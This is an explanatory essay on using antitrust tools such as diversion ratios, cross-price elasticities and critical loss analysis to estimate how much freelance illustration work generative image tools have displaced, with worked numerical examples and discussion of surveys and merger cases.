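# Measuring AI's harm to human workers' markets with the tools of antitrust economics

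## What is being measured, and why antitrust tools might help

Generative AI systems produce the kinds of text and pictures that people once bought only from human workers such as writers and illustrators. How much paid work those workers have lost to AI depends on substitution, meaning how often buyers used AI output instead of human work rather than in addition to it. Competition economists have long measured substitution between products such as cars or groceries, mostly to judge whether two companies should be allowed to merge. Two of their measures are the cross-price elasticity, or how much sales of one product change when the price of another changes, and the diversion ratio, the fraction of buyers leaving a product who switch to a particular rival. Both measures can in principle apply to a human illustrator and an image generator, but they are harder to use there because the generator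 is new and costs almost nothing to use.

### One missing commission

Suppose a magazine runs a spot illustration, a small picture beside an article, in every issue. The art director used to send a freelance illustrator a brief and pay, say, £200. *Editorial illustration* (Kramer) describes the job as an invitation to interpret an idea within set specifications. Now an editor types a sentence into an image generator and gets a usable picture in a minute. Has the illustrator lost a job to AI?

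If the magazine commissioned a picture every month until the week it subscribed to the generator, the answer is probably yes. But it depends on what the magazine would have done this month without the generator, which nobody can observe. It might have paid the illustrator again, licensed a stock photo for a few pounds, used an old engraving that is out of copyright, or run the article without a picture. Illustrators were already losing work in these ways before image generators arrived, and Kramer blames stock art and public-domain images, as well as AI, for the long stagnation in editorial pay.

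An AI-generated picture may not replace the work it appears to replace. In August 2022 Charlie Warzel, who wrote a newsletter for The Atlantic, illustrated an issue about the radio host Alex Jones with a picture from Midjourney, an image generator. Artists protested on Twitter that a well-known magazine was using a computer instead of paying an artist. According to The Decoder's *Artists and designers protest against AI-generated graphics*, Warzel would otherwise have used one of the few stock photos of Jones that other outlets kept using. Warzel wrote, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a blog, that the job "wouldn't go to a different, deserving, human artist" anyway. If that is right, illustrators lost nothing on this picture and a stock library lost a small fee. Warzel had an obvious interest in believing it, but still gave up using the tool, partly out of worry about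 setting a precedent. That worry is reasonable, because an editor who gets used to free pictures may stop commissioning a year later, and a tally of what each image replaced would miss that loss.

Warzel's choice does not seem to have been unusual. DW Innovation's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* describes newsrooms using AI images where they would have used generic stock photos, and notes that few magazines imitated the AI-made covers that drew a lot of attention in 2022. Human artists can also be paid for AI images. The New Yorker commissioned and ran one by the artist David Szauder, according to an April 2026 article in The Verge Today. The same article calls it certain that AI is "stealing art jobs" just after conceding that nobody has the statistics for editorial illustrators.

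To estimate lost commissions from a count of AI images in magazines, a researcher needs the displacement rate. This is the fraction of AI outputs that replaced work that somebody would otherwise have paid a human to do.

Surveys of illustrators provide some evidence of lost work. In 2026, 549 illustrators answered the survey for *AI and the Future of Illustration*, by the British trade body the Association of Illustrators, and 46% of them said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Both figures appear in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a digest by the Beijing newspaper 新京报 of The Bookseller's article *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. The 46% is a share of illustrators, not of jobs, so someone who lost one commission out of forty counts the same as someone who lost all forty. Respondents were also self-selected.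 The association asked illustrators to pass the survey on and told them it would use the data in campaigning, so those with a grievance had more reason to reply. Illustrators also usually learn what a client did instead only at second hand, if at all.

The association warned against blaming AI for all of the trouble, since illustrators also face a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets. The illustrator Sergio Membrillas made a similar point in the design magazine It's Nice That in 2024, attributing the disappearance of mid-priced commissions to both AI and budget cuts. Many of those budgets, he said, "now result in zero expenditure". A client who spends nothing may have generated a picture or gone without one, and the illustrator can't tell which.

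### Substitutes and complements

Two products are substitutes when some buyers would take one in place of the other, so when one gets cheaper, the other sells less. They are complements when buyers want them together, as with printers and ink, so when one gets cheaper, the other sells more. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research on AI and employment, gives an example of each from automation. A self-checkout machine replaces a cashier, so better machines mean fewer cashiers. An autopilot works alongside a pilot, so better autopilots make pilots more valuable.

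An image generator can be either, depending on who uses it and for what. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Make AI Art* (2023) recounts how the magazine's art director brainstormed in Midjourney and then took the resulting idea to illustrators. Midjourney's output served as a rough sketch, and the magazine still hired people. Many cases in the British survey are harder to classify. Of the respondents, 62% had found AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, and clients had asked 36% to trace, alter or redraw one. Clients still paid illustrators for that work, so a count of jobs shows no loss, but the fees may well have been lower, since 31% of respondents reported pressure on their rates.

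Any figure for a whole market nets these cases against each other. If illustrators lose ten commissions to generators and gain three for redrawing AI pictures, the market is down seven, and the people who gained work may not be the ones who lost it. Many AI pictures neither replace a commission nor lead to one. A parent who generates a dragon for a birthday invitation, for example, would not have hired anyone, and economists would call this market expansion. A slower effect, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss for technology in general, is that cheaper production may lead buyers to purchase so much more that employment grows even though each unit needs less labour. Whether that happens with illustration depends on whether clients with cheaper pictures go on to want more human ones, which can't be determined from the definitions alone.

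### Why freelancers suit the method

Antitrust tools fit employees badly. A staff designer at a publishing house draws a salary for making covers, sitting in meetings and fixing other people's layouts, and the house sells books. If a generator takes over the covers, no lost sale appears in any record, because the designer never sold covers separately. The publisher may move the designer to other tasks, hire one designer fewer next year, or publish more books. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, which compares creative occupations that are more and less exposed to language models, found more shifting of tasks than outright replacement of workers, which is roughly what one would expect to see first among salaried staff.

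A freelance illustrator sells finished pictures, so the product market, in which magazines buy pictures, and the labour market, in which they hire people to make them, consist of the same transactions. An illustrator who loses a sale therefore loses a job. This lets an economist treat the illustrator as a small firm and ask where buyers go when they leave, as one would for a brand of cereal.

The two markets are nearly, but not exactly, the same. An illustrator can license an old picture again, which is a sale without new labour. An illustrator who uses AI can finish a piece in two hours instead of six, so commissions hold steady while paid hours, and perhaps fees, fall. Data are also a problem, because employers' payroll records, the cleanest source on jobs, leave out freelancers. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* therefore also uses household surveys that cover self-employment.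 Online freelance platforms partly fill the gap because they keep records of individual jobs.

### What antitrust economists use the measures for

Suppose a grocery chain raises its prices and loses 100 customers, 30 of them to one rival. While the chains are separate companies, the first loses its profit on those 30 customers. If they merge, the common owner recovers that profit at the other chain, so raising prices costs it less and it has more reason to do so. The more customers treat the two chains as substitutes, the greater the risk that a merger will push prices up. Similar reasoning applies to a single company's market power, which is its ability to charge more than competition would normally permit. A seller whose customers have no good alternatives can raise prices without losing many of them.

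*The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2022) uses the merger of two American organic grocers, Whole Foods and Wild Oats, to argue that regulators should focus on this fraction. Lawyers in such cases tend to dispute whether Walmart or Costco is "in the market", since a wider market makes the merging firms look smaller. Conlon and Mortimer think this dispute is mostly irrelevant, because if 30% of Wild Oats customers would move to Whole Foods, the two compete closely, whatever other shops are nearby.

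That argument carries over well to AI. Economists can measure how many buyers moved from gouache paintings to Midjourney pictures without deciding whether the two belong to the same market, a question that debate is unlikely to settle. Conlon and Mortimer also point out that diversion can be measured without a price change, by observing what buyers do when a product gets worse or becomes unavailable. This matters for a product that many people use free or on a flat subscription, because the price of one more picture rarely changes. The drawback, they say, is that diversion measured without prices no longer connects directly to a forecast of how a merger would affect prices. That matters little for the illustrator's question, which doesn't involve a merger.

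Evidence that AI takes work from people does not by itself show an antitrust violation. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the US Supreme Court wrote that the law on mergers protects "competition, not competitors", and the phrase has become a motto of American antitrust. A business that loses its customers to a cheaper or better rival suffers a real harm, sometimes a ruinous one, but this is the kind of competition the law is meant to protect. Suppose a study found that half of all AI-generated magazine pictures replaced a paid commission. That would be strong evidence that generators and illustrators compete closely, but an antitrust lawyer might well take it as a sign that magazines have more choice than before. An antitrust case against an AI company would require some further conduct, such as selling below cost to drive rivals out and then raising prices. Whether illustrators deserve compensation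 for the lost commissions is a question for other areas of law, or for politics.

Labour antitrust, which is easy to confuse with the approach discussed here, deals with employers' power to hold down pay, for example by agreeing not to hire one another's staff or by merging until workers have few other places to work. In October 2022, a US federal judge blocked Penguin Random House from buying its rival publisher Simon & Schuster because authors of expected bestsellers would get smaller advances with fewer publishers bidding for their books. The merger would have left those authors with fewer buyers, whereas an image generator gives an illustrator one more rival seller without reducing the number of potential buyers. Fees can fall in either case, so falling fees alone do not show which is happening.

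### Comparing before and after

Researchers can't observe what a magazine would choose in a world without generators, so they look for a moment when the choice changed suddenly. For text, the obvious moment is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Image generators came out over several months of the same year. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April and dropped its waiting list on 28 September, Midjourney opened its public test version on 12 July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run, on 22 August. A study of illustration therefore has to pick a date from a range, and if it picks the date of ChatGPT, its "before" period already contains some AI pictures. Clients also did not change their habits on the day a generator was released. And the generators of 2022 were crude by the standards of 2026, so a study that ends in 2023 measures substitution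 towards much weaker generators than those illustrators compete with now.

A plain before-and-after comparison will not do, because much else changed over the same months. The usual remedy in studies of freelance work, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, is difference-in-differences: take the change in a group that AI affected and subtract the change, over the same period, in a group that it affected less. With invented numbers for monthly job postings on a freelance platform:

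| Category | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Architectural drafting | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |

The estimate is (700 − 1,000) − (900 − 1,000) = −200. This calculation uses drafting to estimate what would have happened to illustration without the generators, a fall to 900 postings. The further loss of 200 postings, about 22% of that 900, is the estimated effect of the generators.

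The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, that without AI the two categories would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two moved together in the months before the release. If they did, that is reassuring, but it doesn't prove they would have kept doing so. The budget cuts that illustrators complain of could violate the assumption. If clients would have cut 200 illustration postings and 100 drafting postings even without AI, then the true effect of AI is a loss of 100 illustration postings, half the estimate.

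The comparison can also understate the harm. If generators also took 50 of the lost drafting jobs, illustration would have fallen by only 50 without them, and the true effect is 250. Workers can also spread the harm to the comparison group by moving into its market. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their work, and found that the illustrators most exposed to AI competition began drawing characters from a wider range of franchises after an AI launch. That presumably put some of them in competition with the less exposed illustrators who serve as the comparison.

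Even with a sound estimate that 200 postings are missing, we wouldn't know what the 200 buyers did instead. Most may have generated their pictures, but with AI available, some may have switched to writing pieces that needed no pictures, or given the work to an employee who uses a generator. The significance of 200 lost jobs also depends on how many AI pictures the platform's clients made that month. It would be one lost job for every two pictures if they made 400, but one for every 200 if they made 40,000.

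## Cross-price elasticity and the hypothetical monopolist test

A before-and-after comparison looks at how a market changed once the image generator was released. Competition economists more often look at how buyers respond when one product becomes more expensive relative to a rival product.

### Two elasticities and the data they need

Own-price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's sales when its own price rises by 1%. Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in a second product's sales after the same rise. If the price of product A goes up, and B is some other product, then

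own-price elasticity of A = −(% change in sales of A) ÷ (% change in price of A)

cross-price elasticity of B = (% change in sales of B) ÷ (% change in price of A)

The minus sign turns a fall in sales into a positive number. *A Critical Analysis of Critical Loss Analysis* (O'Brien and Wickelgren, 2003) follows the same convention. A positive cross-price elasticity means the products are substitutes, and a negative one means they are complements.

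The consultancy Oxera (2018) gives an example in which A sells 1,000 units with an own-price elasticity of 2, and B sells 500 units with a cross-price elasticity of 1.2 with respect to A's price. If A raises its price by 5%, it loses 0.05 × 2 × 1,000 = 100 sales and B gains 0.05 × 1.2 × 500 = 30. The buyers who would have bought A's other 70 units go elsewhere or buy nothing.

The cross-price elasticity uses the percentage change in B's sales, so it depends heavily on how big B already is. Suppose illustrators sell 1,000 commissions a month while their clients generate 100,000 AI pictures. Illustrators raise their fees by 5% and lose 100 commissions, each of which is replaced by one AI picture. The number of AI pictures goes up by 0.1%, so the cross-price elasticity is 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02. That suggests almost no competition, even though every lost commission went to AI. The reverse elasticity,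 of commissions with respect to the price of AI, is closer to what illustrators want to know. The diversion ratio avoids the problem of B's size because it measures the share of lost buyers who switch to B, which is 100% in this example.

To estimate either elasticity, an economist needs prices that move for reasons unrelated to demand. Suppose hand-drawn pictures come into fashion. Magazines commission more of them, and the busier illustrators raise their fees. Anyone who compared fees with commissions would see both rise and might conclude that higher fees lead magazines to buy more. A price change that starts on the seller's side is more useful. If the pound rises against the dollar, a British illustrator costs an American magazine more, but the magazine wants pictures just as much as before. Any fall in its British commissions is then a response to price, unless whatever moved the pound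 also reduced the magazine's budget.

Generator prices are poor data for estimating cross-price elasticity, because a company may change its subscription price in the same month that it releases a better model. In *Copyright, Meet Antitrust*, which proposes that judges use antitrust methods in copyright cases, Sprigman (2025) writes that past prices of human work are most informative for things that sell in large numbers, like songs or software, and much less so for works that people license rarely and on individual terms. Spot illustrations are somewhere in between, since magazines buy a lot of them but each picture is different and the fees are mostly private.

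### The test, applied to spot illustrations

Antitrust agencies use price responses mainly to decide which products belong in the same market. The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition* (2023), part of the merger guidelines it shares with the Federal Trade Commission, describes the hypothetical monopolist test. In this test, a single hypothetical firm is the only present and future seller of a group of products, while the terms for everything outside the group stay the same. If the firm would raise at least one of its prices by a small but significant amount, usually 5%, and keep it there, the group counts as a market. If too many buyers would leave for the increase to be profitable, the group is too narrow, so the economist adds the closest remaining substitute and repeats the test.

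For human-made spot illustrations, the hypothetical monopolist might be a guild that controls all sales to British magazines. Say it sells 1,000 illustrations a month at £200 each, and each costs £80 to make, including the illustrator's time. The margin is (200 − 80) ÷ 200 = 60%. The guild considers raising the price to £210.

It would earn an extra £10 on each commission it kept and lose £120 on each one that went away. The critical loss is the fraction of sales, L, at which the two effects cancel out. With X for the price rise and m for the margin, both as fractions of the original price:

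X(1 − L) = mL, so L = X/(X + m) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 7.7%

The guild used to make £120,000 a month. It makes slightly more than that if it loses 76 commissions (924 × £130 = £120,120) and slightly less if it loses 77 (£119,990).

The economist then estimates the actual loss, which is the number of clients who would leave for a generator, a stock library or no picture at all. If 50 would leave, the higher fee is profitable, and human-made spot illustrations are a market by themselves. If 100 would leave, the economist has to widen the group. Suppose 60 of those 100 would use generators. AI pictures are then the closest substitute, so the imaginary firm now owns the generators too. Normally this makes a price rise more attractive, as with the merged grocery chains. But if the firm earns £3 on an AI picture, the 60 clients who switch bring in £180, against a shortfall of £3,000 from charging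 £210 for commissions, so the rise is still unprofitable. The wider group may yet pass the test, because the firm needs to raise only one of its prices and could choose the generators'.

The margin is hard to measure. Pittman (2021), in *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis*, points out that the formula needs marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, but companies usually record variable cost, which can differ. An illustrator's main cost is time, and its value depends on what else the illustrator could be doing. An illustrator with no other work has a margin near 100% and a critical loss of 4.8%. One who turns away other work worth £160 to take a £200 commission has a margin of 20% and a critical loss of 20%. A bad year for illustrators therefore lowers the critical loss even if clients' tastes stay the same.

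Estimating the actual loss is harder still. Farrell and Shapiro (2007), in *Improving Critical Loss Analysis*, warn that a wide range of estimates can seem plausible and that people in litigation have an incentive to exploit the range. Surveys may not narrow the range much. Conlon and Mortimer doubt people's answers about a hypothetical 5% price rise, since most buyers would do nothing differently. In the guild's case, raising the forecast loss from 7% to 8%, or by ten clients in a thousand, reverses the test's result.

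A 5% price rise can also be unprofitable for the monopolist even when a larger one would be profitable. Suppose 100 clients would leave at £210, reducing the guild's profit to £117,000, but 600 care enough about human work to pay £300. At that price the guild makes 600 × £220 = £132,000. Pittman recommends checking for this whenever customers differ a lot in how easily they can switch. Magazines and their readers probably differ in this way over AI pictures, so a simple break-even calculation at 5% could wrongly put generators inside the market.

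### What a high margin implies

Companies that want to merge have often used critical loss to argue that their market is wider than the government thinks. A high margin makes the critical loss small, so they can argue that a price rise would surely drive away more customers than that. Farrell and Shapiro recount that Whole Foods and Wild Oats, two organic grocers, used a critical-loss argument to persuade a court that their market included all supermarkets.

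The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro objected in 2003, in a passage Pittman quotes, that "a high gross margin also tends to indicate a small actual loss". A seller who chooses a 60% margin presumably has customers who are not very sensitive to price, because otherwise a lower price would have earned more. For a seller who maximises profit, the own-price elasticity is 1 divided by the margin, or about 1.67 here. An illustrator who raises fees by 5% when no one else does should therefore lose about 8.3% of commissions.

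Some of those clients would hire another illustrator. If all illustrators raise their fees together, clients gain nothing by moving among them, and the group loses only the clients who leave human illustration altogether. Let D be the total diversion inside the group, meaning the fraction of one illustrator's departing clients who would go to any other illustrator. Then

actual loss = X(1 − D)/m

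The actual loss is smaller than the critical loss, X/(X + m), exactly when D, the total diversion inside the group, is greater than the critical loss. O'Brien and Wickelgren derive the same condition. In *Applying Critical Loss for Market Definition in Merger Analysis*, Coate, Ulrick and Yun (2021) treat this test as one of two competing methods, the older of which estimates the whole market's response directly.

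At a 60% margin, D has to be only 7.7% for the price rise to be profitable, which is a surprisingly low bar. Suppose that out of every ten clients who leave an illustrator over a fee, nine switch to a generator and one hires another illustrator. D is then 10%, the group's loss is 0.05 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 7.5%, and the price rise is profitable. Under this test, human-made spot illustration is therefore a market of its own that excludes generators, even though they get nine-tenths of the clients who leave. That may be the right answer for someone worried about a guild's pricing power, but it doesn't help an illustrator who wants to know where the work went.

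The result holds only if the illustrators have the same costs and face the same demand, each sets fees to maximise profit without coordinating with the others, and clients react about as strongly to a small price cut as to a small rise. Marginal cost must also be constant, and the demand curve must be a straight line. If the elasticity instead stays constant as the price changes, O'Brien and Wickelgren calculate that the threshold at a 60% margin drops from 7.7% to 1.4%. They concede that the shape of demand is unknown in most cases.

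Some of the other conditions probably don't hold for illustrators either. If a magazine offers a fixed fee and the illustrator accepts it, the illustrator did not choose the price, so we can infer little from the margin about how clients would react to a higher price. An art director with £200 to spend on a picture may also refuse to pay £210, yet commission no more pictures at £190 than at £200.

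### When one firm buys both labour and AI

In the labour-market version of the test, a sole employer considers cutting pay. The Department of Justice uses this version to examine what other jobs workers could take. Labour economists have a separate, standard formula for whether the employer would replace those workers with software. That formula also gives a cross-price elasticity, but between two inputs that the same firm buys.

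Take a publisher of illustrated guidebooks that makes its pictures with illustrators' hours and AI. When the price of AI rises by 1%, the percentage change in the hours it buys is

s(σ − η)

Here s is AI's share of the firm's costs, and η is the absolute value of the elasticity of demand for the guidebooks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage increase in the ratio of AI to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI and output stays the same.

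The formula combines two effects, which are easier to follow for a price cut. When AI gets 1% cheaper, the firm uses sσ% less labour for each book. Its cost per book also falls by s%, and if it lowers its price to match, it sells sη% more books, which take labour to produce.

Suppose AI is 10% of the publisher's costs, σ is 2, and η is 0.5 because a small price cut sells few extra guidebooks. The elasticity is 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15. If AI gets 10% cheaper, the publisher uses 2% less labour per book and sells 0.5% more books, so it buys about 1.5% fewer hours of labour.

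Another example is a studio that makes short animations for small businesses, many of which would order one if the price came down. AI is again 10% of costs, but σ is 1 and η is 3. The elasticity is 0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.2. After the same 10% fall in the price of AI, the studio uses 1% less labour per animation and sells 3% more animations, so it buys about 2% more hours of labour.

With only two inputs, σ can't be negative, because a firm that uses less of one must use more of the other to keep its output the same. So in this model, cheaper AI can create work for illustrators only by expanding sales.

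The formula assumes that the firm has no other inputs, such as stock photos, and has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. It also assumes that competition makes the product's price follow its cost, and it takes the wage as given. If illustrators accept lower fees to keep their clients, their hours fall by less and part of the loss shows up in their pay.

The formula also describes only small changes from the firm's current position. A publisher that has already replaced half its illustrators with a tool costing a few pounds has a tiny s, and the formula correctly implies that cutting the tool's price by another 10% will barely change its hiring. The tiny s is not evidence that AI had little effect on the publisher's illustrators.

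### Why small price changes reveal little about AI

The hypothetical monopolist test has the same difficulty. Suppose an AI picture costs £4 and the commission costs £200. A client who still pays £200 is evidently not choosing on price, and a 5% increase to £210 is unlikely to change that. An economist would see few clients leave and might conclude that generators are in another market. Raising the price of AI by 5%, to £4.20, would not send many people back to illustrators either. Both cross-price elasticities could be close to zero even if half of all commissions had moved to AI in the previous two years, because the clients who cared about the price difference switched when the generators appeared.

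If the generator is free, a 5% price increase is zero, and its margin as a fraction of price is undefined. In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, Hovenkamp (2026) notes that low or zero marginal costs make price-cost margins difficult to apply to digital products generally, and finds some attempts to use a fall in quality instead of a price rise promising. The Department of Justice also accepts a worsening of quality or service in place of a higher price. For a generator, this might mean longer waits or lower resolution. But someone must then decide how long a wait is equivalent to a 5% price increase, and clients may be no more likely to return to illustrators if the generator becomes slightly slower than if it becomes slightly more expensive.

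The test also depends on its starting price. In a 1956 case against the cellophane maker du Pont, the US Supreme Court treated other wrapping materials as part of the same market because buyers would switch to them. But a monopolist keeps raising its price until any further rise would drive customers away, so their willingness to switch at that price does not show that the alternatives had kept it low. Lawyers call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy.

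AI can produce the reverse mistake. Suppose competition from generators has pushed the usual fee down from £200 to £150, and the most price-sensitive clients have already left. A 5% rise from £150 may lose hardly anyone, so the test puts AI outside the market. The same percentage rise from £200, when those clients were still deciding, might have lost many. Merger investigators can sometimes correct for such mistakes by starting from a price other than today's, such as the one they would expect in a more competitive market. For illustrators, the relevant starting point would be the fee they could charge if generators did not exist, which nobody can observe.

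Even ordinary rivals can fail a 5% test. In a 2012 article that Sprigman quotes at length, the law professors Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna ask whether Coke competes with Pepsi. The two colas sit side by side in the shop at about the same price, but many people who drink one would not switch to the other to save five or ten cents, and some would not switch even if the price of their usual cola doubled. Lemley and McKenna argue that if enough drinkers are like that, antitrust has to put Coke and Pepsi in separate markets. They would rather have courts treat competition as a spectrum, with some products closer to each other than others.

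Testing a larger price increase does not establish whether two products are close substitutes. Sprigman imagines the price of Coke tripling. Some Coke drinkers might then switch to milk, though few people would call milk a close rival to Coke. Commissioned pictures already cost far more than three times as much as AI pictures, and some clients still buy them.

Finding that two products are in different markets also does not rule out a broader market that includes both. The Department of Justice allows markets inside markets, and gives the example of food, baked goods, cookies, low-fat cookies and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies. A narrow group of products can qualify as a market even when it faces strong competition from outside. An economist could therefore use the same evidence to support a market for human-made spot illustrations and another for all magazine pictures.

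### The Brown Shoe criteria

When usable prices are missing, courts can fall back on description. The *Brown Shoe* decision of 1962 includes a list of seven "practical indicia" for recognising a market, and sensitivity to price is only one of them. Here is how they might apply to commissioned and AI-generated spot illustrations:

| Criterion | Commissioned and AI-generated pictures | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
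| Industry or public recognition | Illustrators have their own trade bodies and directories | Separate markets |
| Peculiar characteristics and uses | Both fill the space beside an article, but an illustrator can interpret a brief and discuss it | Unclear |
| Unique production facilities | A studio or a desk, against a data centre | Separate markets |
| Distinct customers | Often the same editors and art directors | One market |
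| Distinct prices | About £200, against a few pounds or nothing | Separate markets |
| Sensitivity to price changes | Usually unknown | Unclear |
| Specialised vendors | Illustrators and their agents, against software companies | Separate markets |

These criteria suit long-established products better than a cheap new product that works in a completely different way. A judge who simply counted rows would find separate markets, even though the price gap is the most likely reason for an editor to switch, and an editor on a deadline may not care whether a picture came from a studio or a data centre.

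Economists have broader objections to the list. Blair and Sodhi (2025), in *Revisiting the Brown Shoe Indicia for Defining Markets*, observe that the 2023 guidelines appear to favour it over the hypothetical monopolist test, even though it dates from well before modern econometrics. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, fears that demoting the test may weaken enforcement against mergers. In *Antitrust Market Definition* (2026), a post in the newsletter The Monopoly Problem, Herbert Hovenkamp calls the two approaches completely inconsistent. On this account, the test is used to find sellers who could charge high prices, whereas the court in *Brown Shoe* worried that a merged firm would hurt its competitors by charging low ones. That makes the criteria a strange guide to monopoly. The court's worry is rather close to the illustrators', but the list gives no way to measure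 how many sales the low prices took.

The law-review article *Market Mayhem* proposes a compromise for cases where the data are too thin for econometrics. It recommends that courts keep the logic of the hypothetical monopolist test and use whatever other evidence bears on substitution, but ignore any Brown Shoe factor unrelated to market power. In the market for illustration, this would mean giving little weight to the studios and data centres, and a lot to what art directors write and say about their choices. Sprigman describes a merger case in which a court did roughly this. It found that loose-leaf tobacco and moist snuff were in separate markets after reading the companies' internal documents and hearing from competitors and distributors that customers did not switch between the two because of price.

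Sprigman also thinks that art directors, because they choose pictures for their work, could give useful answers even to hypothetical questions about what they would license. Conlon and Mortimer trust internal emails and presentations less than data on customer switching, because managers may mention any rival that worries them, including one that takes very few of their customers. An art director's email about trying Midjourney would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't show how many commissions, if any, were later cancelled.

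## The diversion ratio and the ways to estimate it

To find out how many commissions illustrators lost to Midjourney, an economist has to follow the clients who stopped commissioning and count what they used instead. The diversion ratio is the result of that count. If something makes product j less attractive and nothing about product k changes, then

diversion ratio from j to k = (sales k gains) ÷ (sales j loses)

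Suppose the imaginary guild again loses 100 clients when it raises its fee by 5%. Of these art directors, 60 generate a picture with AI, 25 license a stock photo and 15 run the article without a picture, so the diversion ratios are 60%, 25% and 15%. They add up to 100% only because they include the choice to run no picture, which economists call the outside option. Leaving it out would raise the estimated diversion to AI to 71% (60 out of 85).

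We should also count pictures printed rather than drafts generated, because an art director who generates 20 drafts and prints one has filled only one space on the page. If we counted every draft, 60 clients generating 20 drafts each would add up to 1,200 pictures, and the diversion ratio would be a meaningless 1,200%.

Diversion from illustrators to AI can be very different from diversion from AI to illustrators. If image generators disappeared, most people who use them for birthday invitations would not hire anyone, so diversion from AI to illustrators (the displacement rate) could be tiny even when diversion from illustrators to AI is 60%. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, similarly notes in its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) that a large supermarket may be a good alternative for a convenience store's customers, while the convenience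 store is a poor one for the supermarket's customers.

### Diversion and elasticities

The diversion ratio can be worked out from the two elasticities. Multiplying each elasticity by its product's sales gives the number of buyers, in hundredths, that j loses and k gains when the price of j rises by 1%, so

diversion ratio = (cross-price elasticity of k ÷ own-price elasticity of j) × (sales of k ÷ sales of j)

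In Oxera's example, where A sells 1,000 units and B sells 500, the diversion ratio is (1.2 ÷ 2) × (500 ÷ 1,000) = 30%, which matches the 30 buyers out of 100 who moved to B. Market shares can replace sales in the last bracket, since each share is a product's sales divided by the same total.

Because of that last bracket, a substitute with a larger cross-price elasticity can receive less diversion. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, compare a substitute with a cross-price elasticity of 0.03 and a 10% market share to one with an elasticity of 0.01 and a 35% share. If there are 100,000 buyers and the price of j rises by 10%, the first gains 0.3% of 10,000 buyers, or 30, and the second gains 0.1% of 35,000, or 35.

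### Different changes move different buyers

Each buyer of a product has a next-best choice, and the measured diversion ratio is an average over the buyers who left. Conlon and Mortimer's main result is that a price rise, a fall in quality and a complete removal of the product can give different ratios for the same two products, because each makes a different mix of buyers leave.

Suppose 400 of the guild's 1,000 clients are budget titles and 600 are prestige magazines, each buying one picture a month. If they couldn't have an illustrator, 70% of the budget titles would use AI, 20% would use stock and 10% would print no picture. For the prestige magazines the figures are 20%, 45% and 35%. Now compare three changes:

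| Change | Clients who leave | To AI | To stock | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee rises by 5% | 80 budget, 20 prestige | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Delivery takes a week longer | 40 budget, 60 prestige | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| No illustrator is available | 400 budget, 600 prestige | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Each client's second choice is the same in every row. The higher fee produces the highest diversion to AI because it mostly drives away budget titles, which are more likely to turn to AI. The second row matches the third because I have assumed that both kinds of client mind the delay equally. If budget titles minded it more, the second row would be closer to the first.

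In general,

measured diversion ratio = sum over all types of buyer of (type's share of the leavers) × (type's own diversion ratio)

Only the shares of the leavers depend on what changed. This holds if each buyer picks exactly one option and raising the price of j makes nobody want j more and doesn't change how much anyone likes k. The prices must also vary for reasons unrelated to buyers' tastes, which Conlon and Mortimer expect to be the hardest condition to meet with real data. For example, if illustrators quote higher fees to richer magazines, comparing clients who faced high and low fees partly compares rich magazines with poor ones.

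A change in quality gives a valid diversion ratio only if all buyers agree on which direction is worse. A rougher drawing style would put off some art directors and attract others, so it wouldn't give a valid ratio.

Conlon and Mortimer fitted a demand model to 21 years of American car sales and used it to simulate a small price rise and the removal of a car model, which gives second-choice diversion. The outside option was buying no new car that year. After a small price rise, about 20.1% of the buyers who left a typical car model chose the outside option. When the car model was removed, the share was 14.3%, roughly 30% lower. Diversion to the closest rival car was almost the same in both simulations, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

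The gap arises because poorer households in the model are more sensitive to price and also more likely to go without a new car, so a price rise moves more of them. There is no standard correction, because the gap varies in size and direction. In simulated data on breakfast cereal, the outside option got 32.9% after a small price rise and 34.0% after a removal, a much smaller gap in the opposite direction. The 30% gap for cars also comes from a model rather than from records of households switching, so it is only as reliable as the model.

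### Where the numbers come from

A demand model is the most elaborate way to estimate diversion. The economist collects prices, sales and product characteristics, assumes a formula for how buyers weigh price and characteristics, and finds the spread of tastes that best reproduces the sales. The economist can then raise one product's price in the model and count how many simulated buyers switch to each alternative. According to Conlon and Mortimer, the economist Jerry Hausman has argued that this is the only acceptable way to measure a diversion ratio.

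I find that hard to accept, given how sensitive the models can be to their assumptions. When Conlon and Mortimer refitted the car model assuming that all households were equally sensitive to price, diversion to the outside option rose from about 20% to 89%. The typical own-price elasticity fell only from 3.8 to 3.1, so someone who checked only the elasticity could easily have missed the problem.

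The researcher also has to decide how many purchases were possible. In the cereal data, tripling the assumed number of occasions for eating cereal raised outside diversion from 33% to 78%. For pictures, the researcher would have to count the articles, posts and slides that could have carried an illustration but didn't, and I don't see how anyone could do that.

Surveys of second choices avoid most of this. For over fifty years, the research firm MaritzCX has asked new car buyers what they would have chosen if they had to buy a different model. When Sainsbury's and Asda, two British supermarket chains, wanted to merge, the CMA asked shoppers where they would have gone that day if the store had been closed for six months. The CMA usually asks about closures because a survey would find too few shoppers who would leave over a small price rise. Conlon and Mortimer note that an economist can reweight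 the answers to approximate the response to a price change.

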